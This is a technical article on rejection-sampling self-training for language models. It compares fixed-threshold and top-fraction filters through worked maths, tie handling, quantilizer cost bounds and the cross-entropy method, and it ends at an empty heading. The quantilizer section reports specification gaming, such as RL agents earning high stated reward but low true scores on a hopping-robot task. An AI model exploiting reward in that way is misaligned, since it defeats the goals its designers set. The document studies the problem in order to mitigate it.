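# Fixed-threshold and rank-based filters in repeated self-training on rewarded samples

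## The training loop and the two kinds of filter

Developers often improve a language model by training it on text it has written itself. They have the model answer a set of prompts many times, score the answers, discard the weaker ones and train the model on the rest. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this rejection sampling and counts it among the most widely used and least documented ways of fitting a model to human preferences. Other authors call it rejection-sampling fine-tuning or, in more theoretical work, success conditioning.

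A developer can repeatedly train a model on its own best outputs. Whether the model settles or keeps changing depends largely on the rule for discarding outputs. A fixed-threshold filter keeps every output whose reward reaches a set mark. A rank-based filter keeps a set number of the highest-reward outputs, so whether it keeps a given output depends on the others in the batch.

### One round

A round begins with a prompt, such as a request to explain in two sentences why the sky is blue. The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt yields a different answer on each try. Lambert reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

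A scorer then gives each answer a numerical reward, r. The scorer may be a program that compares the final line of a calculation with the known solution and returns pass or fail. It may also be a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgments, which returns a graded score. A filter keeps some of the answers and drops the others.

The last step is fine-tuning, further training that adjusts the model's weights so that the kept answers become more probable. It works by maximum likelihood. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to answer y after prompt x. The developer looks for the weights that minimize

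L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(y | x), summed over the kept pairs of prompt and answer.

Developers also use this loss to train on answers written by people, and it does not include the reward. An answer that scored 0.9 and one that scored 0.6 count equally once both are in the training set. In this form of the loop, the reward affects the model only through the filter, so the choice of filter matters a lot.

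The next round draws its samples from the new model. The starting model is π₀, and π_t is the model after t rounds. Developers differ in which weights they fine-tune. *B-STaR* (2024) distinguishes methods that sample from the latest model but restart each training run from the original weights from methods that continue training from the last checkpoint, the most recent saved copy of the weights. A single round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning can also be one stage in a longer training process. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, the developers drew four candidate chains of reasoning per query from a model they had already trained with reinforcement learning. Filtering left about a million examples, which they used to train a checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning stage.

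### Three filters on the same eight answers

Suppose the model has answered the question about the sky eight times, and a reward model has scored each answer between 0 and 1. The table lists the answers in the order the model produced them.

| Answer | Reward | Fixed threshold, τ = 0.6 | Top fraction, q = 1/4 | Best of K, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | | | |
| B | 0.9 | kept | kept | kept |
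| C | 0.5 | | | |
| D | 0.7 | kept | kept | |
| E | 0.4 | | | |
| F | 0.3 | | | |
| G | 0.6 | kept | | kept |
| H | 0.1 | | | |

A fixed-threshold filter keeps every sample whose reward is at or above a value τ, which does not depend on the current model. At τ = 0.6, three of the eight answers survive, but in another batch all eight might survive, or none. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes a version for answers that are either right or wrong. If the model gives no correct answer to a prompt, that prompt produces no training step. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Human Data* that with such pass-or-fail rewards, every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same filter.

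Rank-based filters compare the samples in a round with one another. The top-fraction filter keeps the best fraction q of them, so with q = 1/4 it keeps two of the eight, however good or bad the eight are. The cut-off is the lowest reward among the kept samples, here 0.7.

The best-of-K filter draws K outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. With K = 4, the eight answers form two groups, A to D and E to H, and the filter keeps B and G. It discards D, which outscores G, because D is in the same group as B. Best-of-4 keeps as many answers as the top-quarter filter but selects less strictly, since a middling answer can survive in a weak group. With K = 8, only B would remain. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) bases its training method on this filter.

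The two kinds of filter may be indistinguishable in a single round. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would have kept the same two answers as the top-quarter filter, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) accordingly treats thresholding and filtering by top percentage as closely related. They behave differently when the rewards change. If all eight rewards were 0.3 higher, the threshold of 0.6 would pass six answers, while the top-quarter filter would still pass only B and D, and its cut-off would rise from 0.7 to 1.0.

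Dong and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their filter does not depend on the absolute level of the scores. In their experiments they subtracted a constant, 4.82 for one reward model, from every score because a rival algorithm trains more stably when scores start near zero. The subtraction did not change which answers their own filter kept. A fixed-threshold filter would have kept a different set unless τ had also dropped by the same amount.

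Some working systems combine both kinds of filter. *EvolveSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, first keeps every attempt with a reward at or above a fixed δ. For each query, it then keeps the attempt with the most tool calls (requests to an outside program such as a search engine). Finally, it selects the k attempts with the most tool calls from the current and previous rounds. The method therefore applies a fixed threshold to reward and ranks attempts by their number of tool calls.

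### Ranking within a prompt or over all prompts

A real round involves thousands of prompts, and a rank-based filter can rank answers within each prompt or across all prompts pooled together. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer per prompt gives rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best answers overall gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The pooled set has a higher average, but it contains two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, where the model did worst. Pooling therefore changes both the prompts and the answers the model trains on.

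A fixed threshold also assumes that a score of 0.7 means the same on one prompt as on another. Dong and colleagues considered a pooled variant that draws one answer for each prompt and keeps the best 1/K of the batch. They judged that it used samples more efficiently, but they mainly ranked answers within prompts because their reward model's scores were not comparable across prompts. This is because such reward models are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the training formula contains only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves those differences unchanged, so the data cannot determine the overall level of rewards for that prompt.

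A fixed threshold on a learned reward has the same difficulty when a developer applies it across many prompts, because one number has to work for all of them. A program that checks for the correct solution does not have this problem. With a single prompt, the per-prompt and pooled rankings are the same, and the mathematics is easiest to follow.

### Distributions, conditioning and KL divergence

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every complete answer it could write. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one and form the model's distribution over outputs. A round of training changes this distribution.

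Take a model that can give only three answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose that the second and third pass a fixed filter. The success rate p, the probability that an output of the starting model passes, is 0.5. Conditioning on success means striking out the first answer and dividing the remaining probabilities by p, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The second answer was one and a half times as likely as the third before, and it still is. In general, the success-conditioned distribution is

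π₀(y | pass) = π₀(y) / p if y passes, and 0 if it does not.

Russo notes that this distribution minimizes the maximum-likelihood loss on successful samples. It is therefore the target of fine-tuning on the samples a fixed filter keeps, and the fine-tuning doesn't require writing the distribution down or computing p.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q it is

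KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. It equals zero only when P and Q agree. In the example, the divergence of the conditioned distribution from the starting one is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence infinite, because the starting model gives the first answer half the time and the conditioned model never does. Dong and colleagues offer KL(π_t ‖ π₀) as an optional penalty on drift, and note that it discourages answers the initial model could not have produced. Exact filtering cannot introduce such answers, since it only redistributes probability among outputs the model already produces.

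A fixed point is a distribution that another round leaves unchanged. A model at a fixed point may still give many different answers to the same prompt, but how often it gives each one no longer changes.

Filtering and refitting are together one step of expectation-maximization, which alternates between forming a target distribution and fitting a model to it. The filter forms the target q by reweighting the model's current distribution, and fine-tuning then minimizes KL(q ‖ π_θ), which amounts to maximizing the likelihood of the kept samples. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, used this correspondence to show that a related procedure raises average reward even when it changes the parameters a lot, and Singh and colleagues applied the idea to language models. With a fixed threshold, every round has the same objective, the probability of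 passing, whereas a ranking changes the objective each round because it changes what counts as passing.

### The idealized case

Three assumptions make the loop simple enough to solve exactly. The first is that samples are unlimited, so each answer appears in exact proportion to its probability. With only eight samples, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand would be missing more than 99% of the time, and a missing answer cannot enter the training set, however good it is.

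The second assumption is that fine-tuning fits the kept samples exactly, so that the model's distribution afterward is the same as theirs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) make this assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* when they analyze retraining on curated samples alone, by allowing the model to represent any distribution. Under this assumption, fine-tuning produces the same distribution whether it starts from the original weights or from the last checkpoint.

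Real training stops somewhere short of fitting each batch fully. At the opposite extreme, a developer takes one small gradient step and then draws fresh samples. Russo proves that for pass-or-fail rewards this step points in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the success rate directly. A loop that fits each batch fully therefore starts with the same step, but it then continues toward a target that the batch has already determined.

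The third assumption is that the same output always receives the same score. It rules out checkers that err at random and tasks in which the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Without it, a filter with a fixed standard can keep changing the model, because each round raises the probability of outputs that pass more often relative to those that pass less often. Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning converges. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, have since proved that it does for a broad class of decision problems, and that the limit is as good as the best behavior that uses only actions the starting model already takes with some probability.

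Under all three assumptions, one round with a fixed-threshold filter brings the model to the success-conditioned distribution. This distribution is a fixed point, so later rounds don't change the model. A rank-based filter keeps changing the model as long as the model's outputs differ in reward, and pushes it toward the highest-scoring outputs the starting model can produce.

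## The idealized case worked through

### A fixed threshold

Take a single prompt and a filter that keeps every output with a reward of at least τ. In the idealized case, round one turns the starting model π₀, with its success rate p, into the success-conditioned distribution:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) / p if r(y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

In round two, the developer samples from π₁. Every sample has r ≥ τ, because π₁ gives no probability to outputs with r < τ and the scorer's rewards have not changed. The filter therefore discards nothing, and refitting the model to its own unfiltered output leaves it unchanged. So π₂ = π₁, and the same argument applies to every later round.

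The distance from the starting model stops growing too. Every output that π₁ can produce is 1/p times as likely as it was under π₀, so

KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) = Σ π₁(y) ln(1/p) = ln(1/p).

If a fixed-threshold filter passes one in ten of the original model's outputs, the first round moves the model by a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Later rounds don't change the model because every output already passes. The first-round move is the smallest that makes every output pass. To see this, let π₀ be the original model, π₁ the model after round one, and p the fraction of π₀'s outputs that pass. Any distribution ρ that produces only passing outputs satisfies KL(ρ ‖ π₀) = KL(ρ ‖ π₁) + ln(1/p), and KL(ρ ‖ π₁) is zero only when ρ = π₁.

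A language model has to make this change one token at a time. In Russo's definition, the success-conditioned model picks each token as often as π₀ would have picked it in answers that go on to pass. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the token's old probability by the ratio of the chance of passing after the token to the chance of passing before it. Suppose 20% of answers that reach some point go on to pass, but 60% of those that continue with "because" do. The conditioned model is then three times as likely to write "because" at that point as π₀ is. In round two both chances are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and no token's probability changes.

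Russo also proves an identity that leads to the same stopping point. For one prompt and a deterministic reward, the χ² divergence of π₁ from π₀, which is the average under π₀ of the squared relative change in each output's probability, equals the relative gain in the success rate. Both are (1 − p)/p, so when p = 0.1, the success rate rises from 0.1 to 1 and both are 9. They also equal what Russo calls action-influence, which measures how much the chance of success depends on what the model chooses. Once every choice succeeds, action-influence is zero, so the model stops changing.

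Raising the threshold between rounds gives the same model as applying the final threshold once. If round one keeps outputs with r ≥ 0.5 and round two keeps those with r ≥ 1.5, the outputs that pass both filters are those with r ≥ 1.5. After any sequence of thresholds, the model is π₀ conditioned on r being at least the highest of them, so a lower threshold that follows a higher one has no effect. If a threshold is above the reward of every output the model can produce, no samples are left to train on.

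A schedule of rising thresholds can still reduce the number of samples drawn. Suppose the rewards of π₀'s outputs follow a standard normal distribution. About one output in 15 passes a threshold of 1.5, so a developer who starts with that threshold needs about 15 draws for each kept sample. A developer who uses thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 in turn needs 3.2, 1.9 and 2.4 draws for each kept sample, or about 7.6 over the three rounds. The idealized case ignores this saving because samples are unlimited.

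The one-round result requires that an output's reward not depend on the model's other outputs. In *Worst-case control via linear programming*, Zhang and Morsky (2025) study evolutionary games in which a population of players takes the place of the model's distribution. Under independent truncation, players survive if their average payoff reaches a fixed threshold, while under dependent truncation a fixed proportion of players survives. They note that independent truncation may need only one round to reach equilibrium, but culling also changes the opponents that the survivors meet.

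In one hawk-dove game, a hawk earns −25 against another hawk and 45 against a dove, while a dove earns 5 against a hawk and 15 against a dove. Suppose that 40% of a large population are hawks, and that a type dies out if its average payoff is below a threshold of 12. Hawks average 17 and doves average 11, so the doves die out. The hawks then face only one another, earn −25 and die out in the next round. This collapse cannot happen when the scorer judges each answer on its own.

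### A top fraction

Now let the filter keep the best fraction q of each round's samples. Suppose for the moment that the reward is continuous, so that no two samples tie, and read π(y) as a probability density. Call the cut-off in round one c₁. Outputs at or above c₁ have a total probability of q under π₀, so the round has the same effect as a fixed threshold at c₁:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) / q if r(y) ≥ c₁, and 0 otherwise.

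In round two, all samples already score at least c₁, and the filter still discards all but the best fraction q of them. The cut-off has to rise to some c₂. The outputs above c₂ have a total probability of q under π₁. Each of them was less likely under π₀ by a factor of q, so their total probability under π₀ is q². Every further round multiplies this by q again. After t rounds,

π_t(y) = π₀(y) / q^t if r(y) ≥ c_t, and 0 otherwise,

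where c_t is the reward that the starting model reaches or exceeds with probability q^t. In words, π_t is π₀ conditioned on its own top q^t. The same calculation as before gives

KL(π_t ‖ π₀) = t · ln(1/q),

so the model moves the same distance from π₀ in every round. Three rounds of keeping the top half produce the same model as one round of keeping the top eighth.

The top-fraction filter is therefore equivalent to a threshold that keeps rising every round. After t rounds, it produces exactly the model that a fixed threshold of c_t would produce in one round. More rounds at that fixed threshold would not change the model, but more rounds of the top-fraction filter would, so its final model depends on how many rounds the developer runs.

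A filter that keeps a fixed share of samples never runs short of them. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) contrasts this approach with classical rejection sampling, which accepts each sample with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. Classical rejection sampling draws exactly from the distribution with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but it often accepts very few samples, so developers turn to methods that always accept a fixed fraction. With q = 0.2, each round takes five draws per kept sample. After three rounds and 15 draws per kept sample, every output meets a standard that the starting model met once in 125 draws.

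The cut-off c_t rises toward the highest reward among the outputs that π₀ can produce, which are called its support. It can't go higher, because exact filtering adds no new outputs. This is a weak restriction for a language model, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens when sampling, the support includes every string up to the length limit, including gibberish that happens to score well.

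Researchers have proved similar limits for estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which search for good solutions by repeatedly fitting a distribution to selected candidates and sampling new ones from it. Zhang and Mühlenbein (2004), in *On the Convergence of a Class of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, showed that these algorithms converge to the global optimum under three widely used selection schemes if the new candidates exactly match the distribution of the selected ones. The survey *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018) points out that the early proofs assume an infinite population, which is the same as assuming unlimited samples. Later rounds depend more on this assumption because they select ever rarer outputs.

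### Standard normal rewards

The table shows how both filters behave when the rewards of the starting model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution. The fixed threshold is 1.0, which 15.9% of outputs reach. The top-fraction filter keeps the best 20%, so it keeps slightly more outputs in round one. For this distribution, the mean reward above a cut-off c is the height of the bell curve at c divided by the probability of exceeding c. At 1.0, the mean is 0.2420 / 0.1587, or 1.53.

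| Round | Fixed threshold | Mean reward | KL from π₀ | Top 20%: cut-off | Mean reward | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.84 | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.84 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.84 | 2.41 | 2.74 | 4.83 |

The fixed threshold gives the higher mean reward after round one, but the top-fraction filter overtakes it in round two. Its gains shrink each round, even though the model moves 1.61 nats further from π₀ each time. The mean reward rises by 1.40 in round one, 0.75 in round two, 0.59 in round three and 0.49 in round four. By round ten, the cut-off is about 5.2 and the mean about 5.4, and the model produces only outputs from the top ten-millionth or so of the starting distribution.

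The reward gained in later rounds depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose instead that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the top-20% filter, the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.98 and then 0.996. Round three adds only 0.016 to the mean, yet like every other round it removes four-fifths of what the model could still produce. The KL divergences are the same as in the table because they depend only on q and t. A developer who watched only the mean reward would think the loop had almost finished.

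### Ties

The top-fraction derivation assumed that no two samples tie. With pass-or-fail rewards, almost all samples tie, so the outcome depends on how the filter handles ties.

Suppose the starting model passes 5% of the time, and the filter keeps the top quarter of each round's samples, breaking ties at random. From every 100 samples, the filter keeps all five passes and 20 randomly chosen failures, so the new success rate is 20%. In round two it keeps all 20 passes and five failures, which raises the rate to 80%. In round three there are 80 passes for 25 places, so it keeps no failures and the rate reaches 100%.

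From then on every sample has the same reward, so the filter keeps a random quarter of them. With unlimited samples, a random quarter has the same distribution as the whole, so the model stops changing. Because the filter treats all passing outputs alike, their relative probabilities are still those of π₀. The loop has therefore ended at the success-conditioned distribution, which a fixed threshold would have reached in one round. The KL divergence from π₀ is 0.14, 1.91 and 3.00 after the first three rounds and then stays at ln(1/p), which is ln 20 for p = 0.05.

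Other ways of handling ties produce different results. A filter might find the reward of the sample at the 25% mark and keep everything at or above it. With a 5% success rate, that sample is a failure, so the filter keeps all 100 samples and the model never improves. A developer might instead break ties by a fixed rule, such as preferring shorter answers. The rule acts as a second reward, and the loop keeps making answers shorter even after they all pass.

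A reward with only a few levels illustrates how the two filters differ. Suppose a scorer marks answers from 1 to 5, and the starting model scores 5 on 5% of them, 4 on 15%, 3 on 20% and less on the rest. With a fixed threshold of 4, the model trained in round one gives three answers that score 4 for every one that scores 5, for a mean of 4.25. Later rounds don't change this, because every answer already passes. The top-quarter filter with random tie-breaking improves more slowly at first, reaching a mean of 4.0 after round one, because it has to include some answers that score 3 to fill the quarter. Its mean rises to 4.8 after round two and 5 after round three, when only answers that score 5 remain.

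A threshold of 5 would have led to the same final model as the top-quarter filter. The two filters therefore lead to different models only when some passing outputs score higher than others. A distribution whose outputs all have the same reward is a fixed point of both filters, provided that the reward meets the threshold. The top-fraction filter has no other fixed points, because when outputs differ in reward, the mean of the top fraction is higher than the mean of the whole. Ferbach and colleagues prove the corresponding result for repeated best-of-K selection with noisy choices.

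A language model with a length limit has a finite number of possible outputs, so the top-fraction filter must eventually stop for it too. If the outputs with the highest reward have a total probability m under π₀, the filter eliminates everything else after ln(1/m) / ln(1/q) rounds, rounded up. For example, if a single best string has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, keeping the top 20% each round makes it the model's only output after 72 rounds. This result depends on the assumption of unlimited samples, because no real batch would ever contain that string.

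### Quantilizers and the cost bound

The formula for π₁ under the top-fraction filter also appears in *Quantilizers* (2016), where Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer as a way to make AI systems safer. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a system that maximizes expected utility.

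The purpose is to limit harm from consequences that the utility function leaves out. MIRI's example is a system built to make money on the stock market, with a utility function that ignores a possible crash. An action's cost is the unmeasured harm it does. Nobody knows which actions are costly, but the designers assume that the trusted distribution has a low average cost, C. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* explicitly assumes that the cost is never negative and that its expected value under this distribution has a known upper limit.

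A bound follows in two steps. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Actions above the cut-off become exactly 1/q times as likely, an action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, and the rest get none. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up then gives

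expected cost ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · cost(a) = C/q.

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as the trusted distribution, and one that samples from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. The second step requires that harm is never negative. If some actions had large hidden benefits, the quantilizer might discard them, and the bound would not include that loss. Carey shows that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the trusted distribution unchanged has a guarantee.

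The same argument covers both training loops, with π₀ as the trusted distribution. A fixed threshold never makes an output more than 1/p times as likely as it was at the start, so the expected cost is at most C/p in every round. The top-fraction filter makes the surviving outputs 1/q^t times as likely after t rounds, so its bound grows to C/q^t. In the normal example, the fixed threshold keeps the bound at 6.3 times C. With the top-20% filter, the bound is 5, 25 and 125 times C in the first three rounds and nearly ten million times C in round ten.

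Each round of the top-fraction loop is an ordinary quantilizer relative to the round before, but the designers trusted only π₀. After t rounds, the model is a quantilizer on π₀ with a fraction of q^t. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the fraction as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk rises until a possibly sudden failure. Repeating the filter lowers the effective fraction even though q stays fixed. The overview also asks where trusted distributions come from and how designers could estimate their expected error. These questions also apply to a language model whose developers have never measured C.

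Some quantilizers use a fixed threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives its quantilizing agent the threshold as a parameter. It leaves open the question of when an agent could adapt the threshold as it interacts with its environment.

The bound can help decide when to stop. In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor treats utility as an estimate of true value that is roughly right on average over the trusted distribution but may be far too high for particular actions. Suppose true value is reward minus cost in the normal example, and C is 0.01. The top-20% filter guarantees a true value of at least 1.40 − 0.05 = 1.35 after round one, 2.15 − 0.25 = 1.90 after round two, and 2.74 − 1.25 = 1.49 after round three. After round four the guarantee is −3.02, which is below the starting model's −0.01. A fixed threshold of 1.0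 guarantees 1.46 in every round, and a fixed threshold of 1.75 would guarantee 1.90.

These bounds are for the worst case, so a weaker bound does not prove greater harm. *When to use quantilization*, a post by Carey, explains that a strategy can have a better bound only by staying closer to the trusted distribution, because an adversary could place all of the cost on whichever action the strategy favors most. Real costs may be distributed differently. The next table shows the share of harmful outputs after filtering, depending on how those outputs score, assuming that one in a thousand of the starting model's outputs is harmful.

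| Rewards of the harmful outputs | Threshold 1.0, every round | Top 20%, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same distribution as other outputs | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Between 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.63% | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 3 | 0.63% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

The top-fraction filter reaches its bound in all three rounds only in the last row. When the harmful outputs score between 1.0 and 1.5, the fixed threshold keeps them indefinitely at more than six times their original frequency, while the top-fraction filter removes them in round two. To know which filter does more harm, a developer would have to know how harm varies with reward.

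Carey's experiments also show that the bound predicts little. Carey trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while its true score depended on how far it traveled and how long it stayed upright. In all three tasks, reinforcement-learning agents earned high stated rewards but low true scores, and the quantilizers earned higher true scores than they did.

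Simple imitation of the demonstrations was harder to beat. The theory offered a guarantee only for a pinball game, where the unmeasured part of the goal could only lower the true score, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation there. They did best on the hopping robot, for which they had no guarantee. The quantilizer that clearly beat imitation on that task kept only the top 1% of demonstrations, so its cost bound was far weaker than those of the more lenient versions.

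## The cross-entropy method: one algorithm with a fixed target or a moving one

In 1997 Reuven Rubinstein published an algorithm for estimating the probabilities of rare events in networks. Within a few years he had simplified it and turned it into a general-purpose optimizer. Both versions of the resulting cross-entropy method use a loop much like the one in self-training: draw samples, score them, keep the best fraction (the "elite set"), refit the sampling distribution to the elite set, and repeat. The cut-off score rises to a preset level and stops in the rare-event version, but keeps rising in the optimizer. The method usually refits simple distributions with a few adjustable parameters, so it also shows what happens when the fit is inexact.

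### Estimating a rare event

*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) starts with a network of five links. The length of each link follows an exponential distribution with its own mean, between 0.1 and 0.4. The task is to estimate the probability that the shortest route from A to B is at least γ = 2 long. This happens about once in 75,000 draws, so direct simulation wastes nearly all of its samples.

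Importance sampling avoids the waste by drawing from a different distribution π, under which long routes are common, and correcting for the change. Each sample x gets the weight

W(x) = π₀(x) / π(x).

If π makes an outcome 50 times as likely as the original distribution π₀ does, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/50. The sum of the weights of the samples that reach γ, divided by the total number of samples drawn, is an unbiased estimate of the probability of reaching γ under π₀.

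The ideal choice for π is the success-conditioned distribution, which is π₀ restricted to outcomes that reach γ. Every sample would then have a weight equal to the unknown probability p, so a single draw would give the answer. But writing down this distribution requires knowing p. The method therefore uses the closest member of a convenient family, here exponential distributions with adjustable means. It measures closeness by KL divergence, so it again fits the distribution by maximum likelihood on the samples that pass.

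At first almost no samples pass, so the method approaches γ in rounds:

1. Draw N samples from the current distribution and score them.
2. Set the cut-off at the lowest score in the best fraction q. If this is above γ, use γ.
3. Refit the parameters by maximum likelihood to the samples at or above the cut-off, giving each sample the weight π₀(x) / π_{t−1}(x).
4. If the cut-off has reached γ, stop and use the fitted distribution for a final estimate. Otherwise, start another round.

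With 1,000 samples per round and q = 0.1, the cut-off in the network example rose from 0.575 to 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. The mean length of the first link rose from 0.25 to 1.69, while that of the third rose only from 0.10 to 0.13. A final batch of 100,000 samples gave an estimated probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. Direct simulation needed 100 million samples and about 2,000 times as much computing time to reach the same accuracy.

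By round three, the samples come from a distribution that already favors long links, so an unweighted fit would count extreme outcomes too heavily. The weights in step 3 restore the proportions those outcomes have under π₀. The target in each round is therefore π₀ conditioned on reaching the current cut-off. In the last round the cut-off is γ, and further rounds at γ would have the same target.

This matters when π₀ describes something real. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) studied how often a self-driving car would get into danger in ordinary highway traffic. They built π₀ from recordings of human drivers and scored each simulated drive by how close, in seconds, the car came to a collision. The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as direct simulation. With the weights, the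 team could still estimate how often such drives occur in ordinary traffic and rank them by their likelihood there. Weights can become numerically unstable when a sample has many random parts, because small differences multiply, so the team had to restrict the search to keep them manageable.

Miller, Corcoran and Schneider (2021), in *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo*, used a variant of the cross-entropy method to estimate the chance that a stray object would pass within 50 meters of either of two satellites. The variant gave 0.000113 from 160,000 samples over 20 rounds, and direct simulation with a million samples gave 0.000111.

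### From estimator to optimizer

To turn the method into an optimizer, Rubinstein treated finding the best solution as a rare event. The natural level γ would be the highest possible score, but the user doesn't know it. The optimizer therefore drops the limit in step 2, lets the cut-off rise, and stops once the cut-off has stayed the same for several rounds, for example five.

It also drops the weights. The rare-event problem specifies π₀, but an optimizer can start from any distribution, so there is no need to correct for the starting one. As De Boer and colleagues point out, dropping the weights redefines the estimation problem after every round. The target in round t is now π_{t−1} conditioned on reaching the new cut-off, so each round's selection builds on the previous one.

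Their example is a game of guessing a hidden string of ten bits, where the score is the number of matching positions. The first round draws 50 strings by fair coin flips and keeps the best five. For each position, the new probability of a 1 is the share of 1s among those five strings. The cut-off score was 7 in the first round, 9 in the second and 10 in the third, after which the distribution produced only the hidden string.

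A second example shows the effect of moving the cut-off. The task is to split five connected nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. There are 16 possible splits, all equally likely at the start. The best scores 28 and the runner-up 26. De Boer and colleagues calculate exact probabilities instead of drawing samples, and set the cut-off at the highest score that splits reach with at least 10% probability. In round one the cut-off is 26, so only the top two splits survive, each now with probability one half. In round two it rises to 28 and only the best split remains. A fixed threshold of 26 would have kept the two splits equally likely in every later round.

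The next table compares these versions with the self-training loops.

| Loop | Cut-off | Weights | Target in round t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-event version | Rises to γ and stops | π₀ / π_{t−1} | π₀ given a score of at least c_t |
| Optimizer, or top-fraction self-training | Rises as long as the samples improve | None | π_{t−1} given a score of at least c_t |
| Fixed-threshold self-training | τ in every round | None | π_{t−1} given a reward of at least τ |

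Fixed-threshold self-training uses the fixed level of the rare-event version but not its weights. With an exact fit, omitting the weights makes no difference, because all kept samples would have the same weight, and equal weights don't affect a maximum-likelihood fit. With an inexact fit, the weights differ between samples, so omitting them changes the result.

Theories of evolution use the same two rules. *On Mathematical Theory of Selection* considers a population in which only individuals on one side of a constant cut-off reproduce, and derives the same one-round result as for the fixed-threshold filter. *Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices* (2017) compares independent truncation (a fixed threshold) with dependent truncation (a fixed share) for players on a square grid, and treats dependent truncation as a generalization of the rule "imitate the best." In those simulations,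 the whole population died out when the fixed threshold was high enough.

### What unlimited samples guarantee

The cross-entropy optimizer is an estimation-of-distribution algorithm. Zhang and Mühlenbein's convergence theorem for these algorithms assumes an infinite population and an exact fit. An exact fit is rarely practical, because a distribution over n-bit strings can need up to 2ⁿ − 1 separate probabilities.

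Qingfu Zhang weakened the second assumption. In *On the convergence of a factorized distribution algorithm with truncation selection* (2004), the score is a sum of terms that each depend on some of the variables, and the model represents the dependencies between those variables. Zhang proved that top-fraction selection then converges to the global optimum for a class of such scores. The proof still assumes an infinite population, as *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* notes, and the model's structure has to suit the problem.

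Simpler models can fail even with unlimited samples. The bit-guessing example used a univariate model, which gives each position its own probability and treats positions as independent. In a fixed-point analysis from the same year, Zhang found that such a model can become trapped at any local optimum for some starting distributions. The analysis used two-candidate tournaments, which are equivalent to the best-of-K filter with K = 2.

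A two-bit example shows how this happens under a top-half filter. Suppose 11 scores 3, 00 scores 2, and the mixed strings score 0. Each bit starts with a 20% chance of being 1, so 11 has a probability of 4% and 00 a probability of 64%. The filter keeps every 11 and fills the remaining places with 00, so 11 makes up 8% of the kept strings. An exact fit would preserve that 8%, and further rounds would double it until 11 was the only string kept in round five. The univariate model stores only the frequency of 1 at each bit, which is 8%, and draws the bits independently, so 11 comes up 0.64% of the time. After the next round, that falls to about 0.02%. The filter doubles the share of 11 each round, but the refit reduces it by more, so the loop settles on 00.

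### Locking in with finite samples

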